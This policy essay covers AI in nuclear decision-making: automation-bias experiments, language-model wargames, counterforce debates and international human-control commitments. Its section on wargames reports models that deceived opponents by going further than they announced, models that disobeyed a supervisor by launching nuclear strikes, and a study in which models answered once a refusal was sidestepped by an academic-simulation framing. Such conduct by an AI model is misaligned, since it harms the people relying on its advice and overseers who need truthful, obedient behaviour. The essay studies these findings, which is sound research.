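Parts of this forecast came true well before 2040. A DeepMind program reached StarCraft's top rank in 2019. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that language models are now entering defense work and that the US military used AI extensively to speed up targeting in its 2026 war with Iran. It also reports that 20 people in an American corps, using the Maven Smart System, performed about as well as a targeting cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

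General-purpose language models became common in offices without first proving themselves at wargames, which RAND expected an AI to do before commanders relied on it. No one has shown that these models give good advice in a nuclear crisis, and there is no public evidence that a leader has used one to decide whether to escalate toward nuclear war.

The closest known case comes from a conventional conflict. In September 2026, CNN reported that AI had given the US military false intelligence about a Chinese ship during the war with Iran. Keating (2026) uses the incident in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* to argue that a human in the loop offers only limited protection. The headline of Biddle's *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care* (2026) makes a much stronger claim. A false report can start a war only if commanders act on it and the other side retaliates,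 so the error alone does not show that war was close.

### Do people believe the machine?

Experiments on automation bias suggest that people sometimes abandon a correct judgment because a machine's output contradicts it. They also ignore good advice from machines, a tendency researchers call algorithm aversion.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2023) tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. People with moderate knowledge and experience of AI relied on its advice more than those with very little or a lot.

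In May 2025, Kahn and Horowitz, joined by Laura Resnick Samotin, repeated the test on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had attended university. The table covers the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against the picture.

| Result | Cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
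| Followed wrong AI advice, share of all trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected correct AI advice, share of all trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 8% | 18% |

Cadets were less than half as likely as the public to follow wrong advice. They also paid more attention to the adviser's quality, changing their answers 8.5 percent of the time when told it had been tested extensively and 4.6 percent when told it was still in testing. Kahn and colleagues think military education and training with AI may explain the difference, but the experiment cannot prove this. The cadets were also better at the task, answering 77 percent correctly in practice compared with the public's 52 percent. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but confidence may still have played a part.

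The high rate at which people reject correct advice weakens the case that AI could expose false alarms. An officer who believes an attack is coming may ignore a program's correct assessment that there is none. In 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

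Identifying aircraft is very different from assessing a nuclear warning. The participants could see the aircraft, while an officer in a bunker may have nothing to check a warning against. The test also could not measure errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine gives no alert. Automation bias may also be worse with very reliable systems. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review, which found that people made more such errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. A nuclear warning system that gave one false alarm in 20 years would be very reliable, but its operators might be badly prepared for that alarm.

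### Language models at war

Other experiments test language models instead of people. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had models act as the leaders of invented countries, with options that ranged from trade agreements to nuclear strikes. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all the models escalated at first. Peaceful actions were more common than violent ones, but most of the models occasionally made sudden violent or nuclear moves. A 2025 study found similar behavior in 12 newer models, some of which disobeyed a supervisor's orders by launching nuclear strikes.

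Payne (2026) ran a more elaborate test at King's College London, reported in *AI Arms and Influence*. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely modeled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in all.

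On each turn, both models went through the same steps:

1. They assessed the situation and the opponent's credibility.
2. They predicted the opponent's next move.
3. They announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could be different.

The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. A nuclear action had a 5 to 15 percent chance of accidentally becoming more severe, and only the side that took it knew the escalation was an accident.

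At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, those meant for the battlefield, in 20 of the 21 games. Models threatened a strategic nuclear attack, one against the enemy's homeland, in about three-quarters of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini deliberately chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen a lower level of escalation, and a simulated accident raised it to all-out war.

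The models often deceived each other. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 percent of the time at low levels of escalation, but at middle levels they went further than announced 70 percent of the time. Even when a model analyzed its opponent well, it sometimes predicted wrongly. Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's empty threats might be hiding a real strike, but still predicted that GPT-5.2 would not strike, and lost.

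No model chose any of the eight options that gave ground, which ranged from a minimal concession to surrender. The models sometimes reduced the violence, but never went further than returning to the starting position. Opponents de-escalated only 25 percent of the time after a nuclear threat or strike.

GPT-5.2 played very differently when games had a known deadline. Without one, it lost all four of its games against other models, usually by showing restraint. With a deadline, it won six of eight and used nuclear weapons every time. Payne warns that a model that seems safe in one setting may be dangerous in another. However, the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, which may account for part of the change.

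*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) found a similar effect in 320 simpler games with four models. War broke out in 65 percent of the standard games and in every game where the players knew there would be exactly ten rounds. Letting the models communicate made war less common.

### One model, three results

The rules of Payne's game may have caused much of the escalation. The side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a large enough lead won the game. A concession therefore lost ground, and a nuclear strike could win. Some scenarios also included a warning that an opportunity might not come again. A real leader who used nuclear weapons would face dead civilians, frightened allies and perhaps the loss of the country, but in the game, these affected the score only through damage to forces.

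Two later studies support the suspicion that the task matters a great deal. Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, gave eight models 76 crisis scenarios and asked them to choose among no escalation, conventional threats or force, and nuclear threats or force. They also asked about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. They varied the countries and wording and ran each question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers.

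In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to make the last move in a board game in which only their side had nuclear weapons. Launching them guaranteed victory, and the opponent could not retaliate. The instructions did not mention civilians or morality.

All three studies included GPT-5.2.

| Study | Task | How often GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
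| Payne | A long game against another nuclear power | 9 of the 14 times it played a side |
| Jensen and colleagues | One multiple-choice decision | Under 2% of answers |
| Touchent | One move against a defenseless opponent | 93–100% of runs |

Repeated decisions explain some of the gap between Payne's results and the benchmark of Jensen and colleagues. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two sides made about 31 decisions in total. If each decision had an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, about 47 percent of games would include it. In fact, 95 percent did, so differences in the rules, the opponents or the stories must explain the rest of the gap.

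We therefore can't treat any of these percentages as the chance that a model would recommend a nuclear strike in a real crisis. They do show that small changes can affect what a model does. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning Touchent's game, it launched in 40 percent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. In a separate test with English instructions, telling it to reason in Japanese instead of English cut its launch rate from 93 to 37 percent. Four other models launched in nearly every run regardless of language.

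The models in the benchmark were also inconsistent. All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation questions. On 24 percent of them, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models also recommended a nuclear threat or strike more often when advising North Korea (31 percent of answers) than when advising the United States (10 percent). Some of this difference may reflect the countries' real doctrines, so Jensen and colleagues do not call it bias.

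Nuclear threats may be a more realistic worry than nuclear strikes. All the models in the benchmark almost always avoided nuclear use, but they recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent of answers, depending on the model. If an AI adviser often suggests threats, officials could come to see them as normal.

### Would a model advise a real leader the same way?

A real adviser can ask for more information, suggest a private message to the enemy or recommend waiting an hour, but most of these experiments allow only a fixed list of moves. When Jensen and colleagues let models reject the list on a sample of questions, the models did so in 19 percent of answers about escalation. They mostly combined the listed options or attached conditions, for example by proposing diplomacy backed by pressure.

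Models may also choose differently in a game than they would in a real crisis. Touchent found that several of them refused to answer when he asked directly about nuclear use, so he presented the decision as a move in an academic simulation. This made the experiment possible but also removed a reason for caution. A military system would have its own instructions, documents and safeguards, and might behave differently. The results also depend on which models were tested, and companies replace their models every few months.

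Few studies compare models with human players. Payne's tournament and the benchmark had none, so they cannot show whether experts would have escalated less under the same rules. *Human vs. Machine* compared models with national-security experts in a US–China game without nuclear options. The models could respond more aggressively than the experts, and their responses changed with details of the scenario. However, the experts were also playing a game, and they may choose differently in a real crisis.

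The biggest gap in the evidence is how a model's recommendations affect a leader's decisions. The aircraft experiments measure how people respond to advice about a picture, and the wargames measure advice that nobody has to follow. A better test would give experienced officials a realistic crisis, assign some an AI adviser and others a human one, and compare their decisions. Some of the AI's advice should be wrong, and participants should be able to question it.

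### Would AI magnify human errors or help correct them?

Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that current systems are already dangerous because of their effect on human judgment. They warn that AI could amplify leaders' blind spots, speed up escalation and overwhelm leaders with information during a crisis. Paul Slovic is a psychologist known for his work on "psychic numbing", people's failure to feel more concern as the number of lives at risk grows.

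The experiments show how AI advice could make a blind spot worse. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat in one run out of five. An aide who favors a threat and asks five times has a 67 percent chance of getting that recommendation at least once. If the aide shows the president only that answer, it will look like independent confirmation of the aide's view. The wording of the question could also tilt the answer toward that view. In the benchmark, adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike raised one model's rate of nuclear recommendations by eight percentage points.

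Others see more to gain from AI advice. Peters (2026), in *AI in the nuclear fight?*, thinks AI could help people understand how a crisis might escalate, but says responsible governments cannot leave the decision to use nuclear weapons to a computer. Payne likewise sees his tournament as a research tool, because models can play thousands of crises, far more than human experts have time for, and may find dangerous sequences that planners missed. Geist and Lohn thought a proven AI adviser could reduce human error. They considered sharing one with an adversary so that both sides would know how far they could go before risking escalation, though the adversary could then go right up to that limit.

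These benefits are easiest to get in peacetime. Planners can run a scenario hundreds of times, change its wording and the country involved, and ask experts to find out why a model recommended a strike. They can also throw away the result. During an attack warning, a president with a few minutes to decide could do none of this, and might see only one answer.

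## Should states build these capabilities or restrain them, and what have they agreed?

A government that worries about these dangers can try to stay ahead in counterforce, or it can seek agreements that limit everyone. So far governments have agreed on little. Most nuclear-armed states have promised that people will control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but no agreement restricts the use of AI to find a rival's nuclear forces.

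### The case for better counterforce

Lieber and Press think the United States should reconsider its old reasons for restraint. In their Belfer Center summary, they write that a disarming strike seemed impossible during the Cold War, so weapons designed for one would have provoked an arms race without being much use. They argue that such a strike now looks possible against some countries, and that better counterforce capabilities might discourage an enemy from starting a conventional war, deter it from using nuclear weapons if it was losing, and protect American and allied cities if it used them anyway.

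They also argue that restraint would gain the United States little. The sensors and precision weapons that threaten nuclear forces are mostly the ones it needs for conventional war, so it will build them whatever its nuclear policy is. Rivals will feel threatened and respond, which makes an arms race "nearly inevitable".

Charles Glaser and Steve Fetter, two American security scholars, are among those who disagree. They argue that counterforce cannot disarm a major power, and that trying to do so leads the rival to build a larger arsenal and adopt riskier postures. If a rival wants *S* warheads to survive an attack that destroys a share *p* of its force, it needs

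N = S / (1 − p)

warheads in total. To keep 100 after an attack that destroys 80 percent, it needs 500. If the attacker improves to 90 percent, the rival needs 1,000, and at 95 percent it needs 2,000. A rival that keeps up will still have 100 warheads left after an attack, and the attacker will face four times as many if the rival fires first. If the rival can't afford to keep up, it can prepare to launch under attack instead, which is cheaper but more dangerous.

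This argument is strong for China and Russia, which can afford to respond. It is weaker for North Korea, which has fewer resources and whose launchers American and South Korean weapons can reach within a few minutes. But the same satellites, submarines and bombers can threaten all three countries, and China cannot tell from their design which country the United States intends to target.

Lieber and Press are probably right that the United States will keep improving its sensors. Restraint may still be useful, because the United States can choose how many warheads to deploy, where to station its missiles and whether to connect its tracking systems to nuclear war plans.

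### Are arms cuts dangerous?

Lieber and Press warn that further nuclear cuts could be destabilizing, because they leave fewer targets for conventional weapons that no nuclear treaty limits. Suppose two rivals each have 400 single-warhead missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads per silo. An attack on all 400 would take 800 warheads, twice as many as the attacker has. If both sides cut to 200, the attacker would need 400 and have only 200, so the cut would make neither side more vulnerable to the other's nuclear missiles. But it would halve the number of silos that an attacker's conventional weapons would have to destroy.

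Now suppose that one side also has 300 conventional missiles that can destroy silos just as well. Before the cut, it has 700 weapons but needs 800 for a disarming strike. After the cut, it has 500 and needs only 400, so a disarming strike becomes possible.

The example depends on conventional missiles that are accurate enough for an almost direct hit. A treaty could in principle limit these missiles too, but armed forces want them for ordinary wars, so governments would be giving up much more than a nuclear option.

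In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), Arms Control Association director Daryl Kimball suggests that the five nuclear powers recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) freeze their strategic launchers at current numbers instead of cutting them. Russia and the United States each have fewer than 800, China has about 550 including unfilled silos, and Britain and France have about 96 between them. A freeze would avoid Lieber and Press's objection because it would not reduce the number of targets.

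It would also leave large loopholes. China could load missiles into its empty silos. Lieber and Press estimate that the United States could add 400 warheads to its existing Minuteman missiles and 500 to 1,000 to its submarine missiles without building new launchers.

Kimball thinks states could verify a freeze with their own satellites and other remote sensors. That should work for silos and submarines, which are hard to build in secret. Mobile launchers are a problem because satellites used to count them can also help to target them. But counting takes much less surveillance than targeting. A state could park its launchers in the open for a few hours on agreed days, so a rival could count them without learning where they would go in a war.

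### What Lieber and Press advised in 2023

In their 2023 paper on three nuclear powers, Lieber and Press responded to China's buildup by recommending a change in American targeting policy that brings them closer to their critics. Current policy is to aim nuclear weapons only at military targets, even in retaliation for an attack on American cities. Many of those targets are hardened and require several warheads each, so every new Chinese silo increases the number of warheads that the United States thinks must survive a first strike.

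A third nuclear power makes this worse. If Russia attacked and the United States used its surviving weapons to retaliate, it might have too few left to deter China. Lieber and Press call this the "third man in" problem. If all three countries try to solve it by building more weapons, each will add to the others' fears.

They propose a hybrid strategy in which the United States would keep and gradually improve its counterforce weapons, mainly to threaten smaller arsenals such as North Korea's. To deter an all-out attack on its own territory, it would threaten to retaliate against cities. If retaliation took 100 warheads, they write, a total force of 1,000 might be enough to guarantee that 100 survived, and that total would not have to rise each time China built another silo.

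The obvious objection is that this means deliberately threatening to kill civilians, which American policy has ruled out since 2013. Lieber and Press reply that many military targets are in cities, so current plans would kill millions of people anyway. They cite Fetter and Glaser to support their criticism of current policy.

The 2023 paper thus accepts that some American choices could help avoid an arms race, which the 2017 advice had called nearly inevitable. The dispute over counterforce remains, because Lieber and Press would keep weapons that can greatly reduce the damage a large nuclear power could inflict. They say the existing ones, sized for Russia, are more than adequate against China's smaller force. Chinese leaders who read that would still have reason to expand their arsenal.

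The end of New START has made the choice more urgent, because no treaty now prevents the United States from adding the warheads.

### What governments have promised about AI

The table lists the main commitments on human control of nuclear weapons, most of them taken from a compilation by the Arms Control Association. REAIM is a series of international summits on the responsible use of military AI.

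| Date | Who | Wording | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | United States, Britain, France | "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | None; working paper for the NPT Review Conference |
| September 2024 | States endorsing the REAIM "Blueprint for Action" | Nearly the same as in 2022 | None |
| November 2024 | Presidents Biden and Xi | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | None; joint political statement |
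| Fiscal year 2025 | US Congress | AI should not compromise "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on nuclear use | US law, but worded as a statement of policy |
| December 2025 | UN General Assembly | "Demands" human control and oversight of NC3 | None; a recommendation |
| February 2026 | India | Nuclear decisions "will remain under human control" | None; speech in Geneva |
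| May 2026 | United States | Keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for "informing and executing" the president's decisions | None; national report |
| 2026 | Russia | Human judgment plays "a decisive role" | None; national report |

Britain also promised in June 2022 to maintain "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times. France repeated the 2022 commitment in its report to the 2026 NPT conference. China's arms control white paper of November 2025 says that people must take "ultimate responsibility" and that weapons systems must stay under human control. Pakistan supports the principle and wants every nuclear-armed state to endorse it. Israel and North Korea have made no such statement.

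China did not sign the Blueprint for Action, according to AFP's *Humans not AI should control nuclear weapons* (2024). Two months later, Xi and Biden made their joint statement. Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, say it echoes the 2022 American, British and French document but is narrower. The joint statement mentions only the decision to use nuclear weapons, while the 2022 document also covers actions that inform that decision.

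The Trump administration has kept the American policy. The 2026 wording still includes "informing" but drops "all actions critical to" the president's decisions. If the change was deliberate, it could leave more room for AI, since one officer reading a machine's summary to the president might satisfy the new version. The drafters may also have only wanted a shorter text.

The administration is much less willing to turn the policy into an international rule. Kimball says diplomatic efforts on this subject have stalled under Trump. Support had already weakened by 2023, when the United States dropped the nuclear commitment from the published version of a declaration on military AI.

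Russia objects to terms such as "meaningful human control" in international agreements because international law does not define them. The objection is partly fair, since SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI-nuclear nexus* (2025) also notes that states have not clearly defined which actions must stay under human oversight. But Russia could propose a definition, and its own phrase, "a decisive role", is at least as vague.

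### Why did nuclear states vote against human control?

On December 1, 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems. *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) demands human control and oversight of all NC3 systems. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies stating that these systems will not autonomously initiate a decision to use nuclear weapons.

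The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, and China, India and Pakistan abstained. None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted in favor, although seven say they accept the principle.

The text suggests two reasons. It calls for oversight of whole command systems, not just the launch decision, and this could cover thousands of routine functions. It also opens by calling the total elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use, and the nuclear powers may not have wanted to endorse that statement.

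The United States also opposed a broader resolution on military AI, though it had voted for a similar one in 2024. It said the new text could lead toward "a global governance regime" (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The broader resolution passed in committee by 166 to 5. Britain and France were not among the five, so their vote on the nuclear resolution does not seem to reflect a general objection to UN action on military AI.

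At the NPT Review Conference in May 2026, states made further national statements but no joint commitment. The conference was the third in a row to end without consensus. Kimball says the five nuclear powers forced the removal of every passage that would have committed them to begin disarmament negotiations. The final draft asked only for constructive dialogue, and states did not agree even to that.

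On December 4, 2026, the 75 countries that have committed to abolishing nuclear weapons urged the nuclear-armed states to keep their arsenals under human control, according to WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). None of the 75 has nuclear weapons, so only the nuclear-armed states can carry out the request.

Talks on conventional autonomous weapons have also produced little. In November 2026, opposition from the United States, Russia and other large arms producers weakened an agreement, which did not decide whether future rules would be binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

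### What "human in the loop" leaves out

Few leaders would want to give up the power to start a nuclear war, so it is easy for them to promise not to hand it to a machine. For this reason, Christopher Ford, who led the State Department's arms control work for part of the first Trump administration, calls the Biden–Xi statement "low-hanging fruit" in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* (2026).

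Other uses of AI are much more likely, and the promises cover few of them. The table takes the two main versions literally.

| Use of AI | Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | American, British and French paper, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering a nuclear launch | Covered | Covered |
| Judging whether a warning is real | Not covered | Covered if "critical to informing" the decision |
| Drafting options for a president | Not covered | Covered if "critical to informing" the decision |
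| Tracking a rival's launchers or submarines | Not covered | Not covered, unless the tracks inform a nuclear decision |
| Choosing conventional targets that a rival's nuclear forces also use | Not covered | Not covered |

Even where the 2022 paper applies, it does not specify what a person must do. Someone could meet the requirement by studying the raw data for ten minutes or by pressing a button to accept the software's conclusion. Ford cites a report that an operator using Project Maven could approve 80 targets in an hour, or one every 45 seconds, compared with 30 without it, or one every two minutes. A rule that requires only human approval would not distinguish between these speeds. Ford does not claim that operators using Maven are careless, and the software may make them more accurate.

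Automation bias makes this gap more serious. The Nuclear Threat Initiative adds that AI could speed up a crisis until leaders have to rely on it to keep up. They would still have the authority to decide but would not have time to check the information they were given.

AI is already part of the work around these decisions. According to Kimball, the head of US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, told Congress in March 2026 that AI was now "integral" to its mission of analyzing large streams of data.

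Kimball wants states to ban AI from choosing nuclear targets, including when a president asks for new options during a war. Ford thinks AI could help in that situation. A president who wants to spare certain targets currently has only minutes to change a prepared plan. Software might quickly design an alternative and estimate how many civilians the new plan would kill. Ford admits that the public knows very little about the existing options, so it's hard to judge how much better the software would be. His argument also depends on the software's estimates being right when nobody has time to check them.

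Ford goes further, suggesting that once full-scale nuclear war has begun, there could be some logic in letting AI find and attack the enemy's remaining weapons by itself, because speed would matter more than judging the enemy's intentions. He recognizes that this would be inconsistent with the Biden–Xi statement. To prepare for it, a military would have to build and test the system that the statement is supposed to rule out, and trust that nobody would switch it on too early.

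None of the promises would stop a state from using AI to prepare a disarming strike. Even if people approved every step of a program that tracked a rival's launchers, the rival would be just as frightened. To reduce that danger, limits would have to cover sensors and weapons as well as launch decisions.

### Keeping weapons away from mobile launchers

Geist and Lohn suggest one such limit, an agreement to keep weapons too far from mobile launchers to reach them quickly. The table assumes a cruise missile that flies at 800 kilometers per hour, a launcher that can drive at 30 kilometers per hour in any direction, and a warhead that destroys launchers within 3 kilometers.

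| Distance of the weapon when fired | Flight time | Distance the launcher can cover | Minimum weapons per launcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 km | 10 minutes | 5 km | 3 |
| 500 km | 38 minutes | 19 km | 40 |
| 1,000 km | 75 minutes | 38 km | 157 |

A 1,000-kilometer limit would make unguided cruise missile attacks on moving launchers hopeless. It would protect the launchers much less against ballistic missiles. A ballistic missile fired from a submarine might still arrive in 15 minutes, and about ten warheads, allowing for overlap, could then cover every place a launcher might have reached. The limit would also fail against weapons that can correct their aim in flight.

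Russia and China would gain most, since they rely on mobile launchers much more than the United States does. The United States would give up useful positions for its ships and aircraft. In return, it would probably want something such as a rule keeping Russian and Chinese missile submarines away from American coasts, which would give American leaders more warning time.

Satellites and radar could check where ships and large aircraft are, but not submerged submarines. If a state cheated, a destroyer traveling at 55 kilometers per hour would need about 16 hours to get from the 1,000-kilometer line to within 130 kilometers, which would give the launchers' owner time to disperse them. An aircraft would need about an hour, and a submarine might arrive without warning.

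The limit would also need an exception for Korea, where it might matter most. All of mainland South Korea is less than 500 kilometers from North Korea, and South Korea will not give up the weapons that defend it against invasion. Elsewhere, the most valuable launchers may already be deep inland, where a coastal limit adds little protection.

### Could states agree not to track submarines?

States could also promise not to follow each other's missile submarines, or to stay out of agreed patrol areas. All five NPT nuclear powers have such submarines, so each would gain some protection, though not equally. Ford points out that better detection could threaten American, British and French submarines in the open ocean and expose Russian and Chinese ones in their defended bastions. He finds it unclear who would benefit overall.

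If submarines remain very hard to detect in the open ocean, a ban would mostly protect Russia and China, because the United States is better at hunting submarines and its own are already hard to find. The United States may also find it useful to be able to threaten its rivals' submarines. Ford recounts how American forces in the 1980s prepared to attack Soviet missile submarines in their bastions and to disrupt the communications that controlled them. Some officials hoped that showing part of this ability would deter the Soviet Union from starting a war. If AI made submarines easier to find in the open ocean, the United States might value a ban more because its own would be at greater risk, but by then its rivals would have less reason to accept one.

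Verification would be very difficult, because a submarine that follows another undetected leaves no evidence. Suppose the owner's searches detect a follower on 20 percent of patrols, and each patrol's result is independent. A rival that followed ten patrols would have an 89 percent chance of being caught at least once, but one that waited for a crisis and followed a single patrol would have only a 20 percent chance. The agreement could therefore discourage routine tracking but fail in a crisis, when it would matter most.

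A ban on sensors would be even harder to define. Navies also use seabed microphones to find attack submarines, which threaten their surface fleets, and a software change could return the same microphones to tracking missile submarines. States might have more success limiting visible behavior, such as sending drones to wait outside a rival's submarine base.

### Rules for incidents with autonomous systems

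Encounters between ships and aircraft are easier to regulate because both sides can usually see what happened. The United States and Russia already have an Incidents at Sea agreement for crewed vessels and aircraft. A version for autonomous systems could set minimum distances, require drones to identify themselves near crewed ships, and provide a way to report malfunctions quickly.

States could agree that the owner of an autonomous weapon is responsible for what it does, whatever the cause. This would help most with the problem that nobody can tell an attack from an accident. The owner could still explain an incident as a software failure but would remain responsible for it, and so would have a reason to test the software better.

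The United States might gain more than its rivals, because it often flies surveillance drones near their territory. Russia and China may not want rules that protect those flights from harassment. But the rules would also protect their navies' uncrewed systems, and all sides would have fewer unintended crises.

Video, radar tracks and wreckage could show whether a drone came too close, but probably not whether someone ordered it to. A state could cheat by ordering an attack and reporting a malfunction once or twice, but a long series of such reports would stop being believable. The agreement would be much less useful during a war, when attacks on military drones would be expected and nobody would be following peacetime rules.

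### Reviews and firebreaks

A government can make its own nuclear forces safer without waiting for other countries. The Nuclear Threat Initiative recommends fail-safe reviews, in which independent experts periodically examine nuclear systems for ways that accidents, misunderstandings or unauthorized people could cause a launch. It thinks AI undermines some assumptions behind earlier reviews, for example that equipment works as designed and that testers can check it adequately.

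The European Leadership Network (2024), a security policy group, suggests asking whether a state repeats its reviews as technology and threats change, and whether it acts on their findings. It also recommends backup systems that can take over if AI fails. For a warning center, this could mean keeping staff who can interpret radar data without the software and having them do so regularly.

Every nuclear-armed state would gain from a rival's honest review, because a mistaken launch endangers the target as well as the state that launches. A state that faked its own review would mainly harm itself. This makes reviews much easier to adopt than limits on weapons. But rivals would have to take the results on trust, since no government will publish the weaknesses of its command system. Governments could still exchange review methods, or announce general changes such as a second human check. Reviews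 would not reassure a country that thinks its rivals can see its launchers.

Kimball also proposes "firebreaks", automatic barriers that stop AI from taking any step toward nuclear use without human approval. One would physically separate AI that analyzes warnings from the systems that transmit launch orders. This would prevent a software error from directly causing a launch, but a false warning could still persuade a president to give the order. Foreign inspectors could hardly confirm the separation without learning secrets about the command system. A state that cheated by connecting the two might save a little time, but it would risk an accidental war, so most states have good reasons to keep them apart anyway.

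In July 2026, Nobel laureates, technologists and nuclear experts issued the Rome declaration, which the Arms Control Association describes as an appeal to governments to avoid the reckless use of AI in nuclear operations, with help from the companies that develop it. The declaration binds no government, so there is no compliance to verify. Its main use may be political, since it gives officials who want talks prominent supporters.

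Kimball, who spoke at the meeting that produced the appeal, wants nuclear-armed states to report regularly on their use of AI in command systems to a standing group of government experts. States could leave out anything embarrassing, but the group could at least work on the definitions that Russia says are missing. Perry World House thinks agreements on AI and nuclear weapons may be easier to reach than most other nuclear agreements. It notes that companies' AI testing standards are already partly public, so diplomats could refer to them without revealing military secrets. It is also designing its proposals around what China might accept, which is sensible because China abstained on the UN resolution instead of opposing it.
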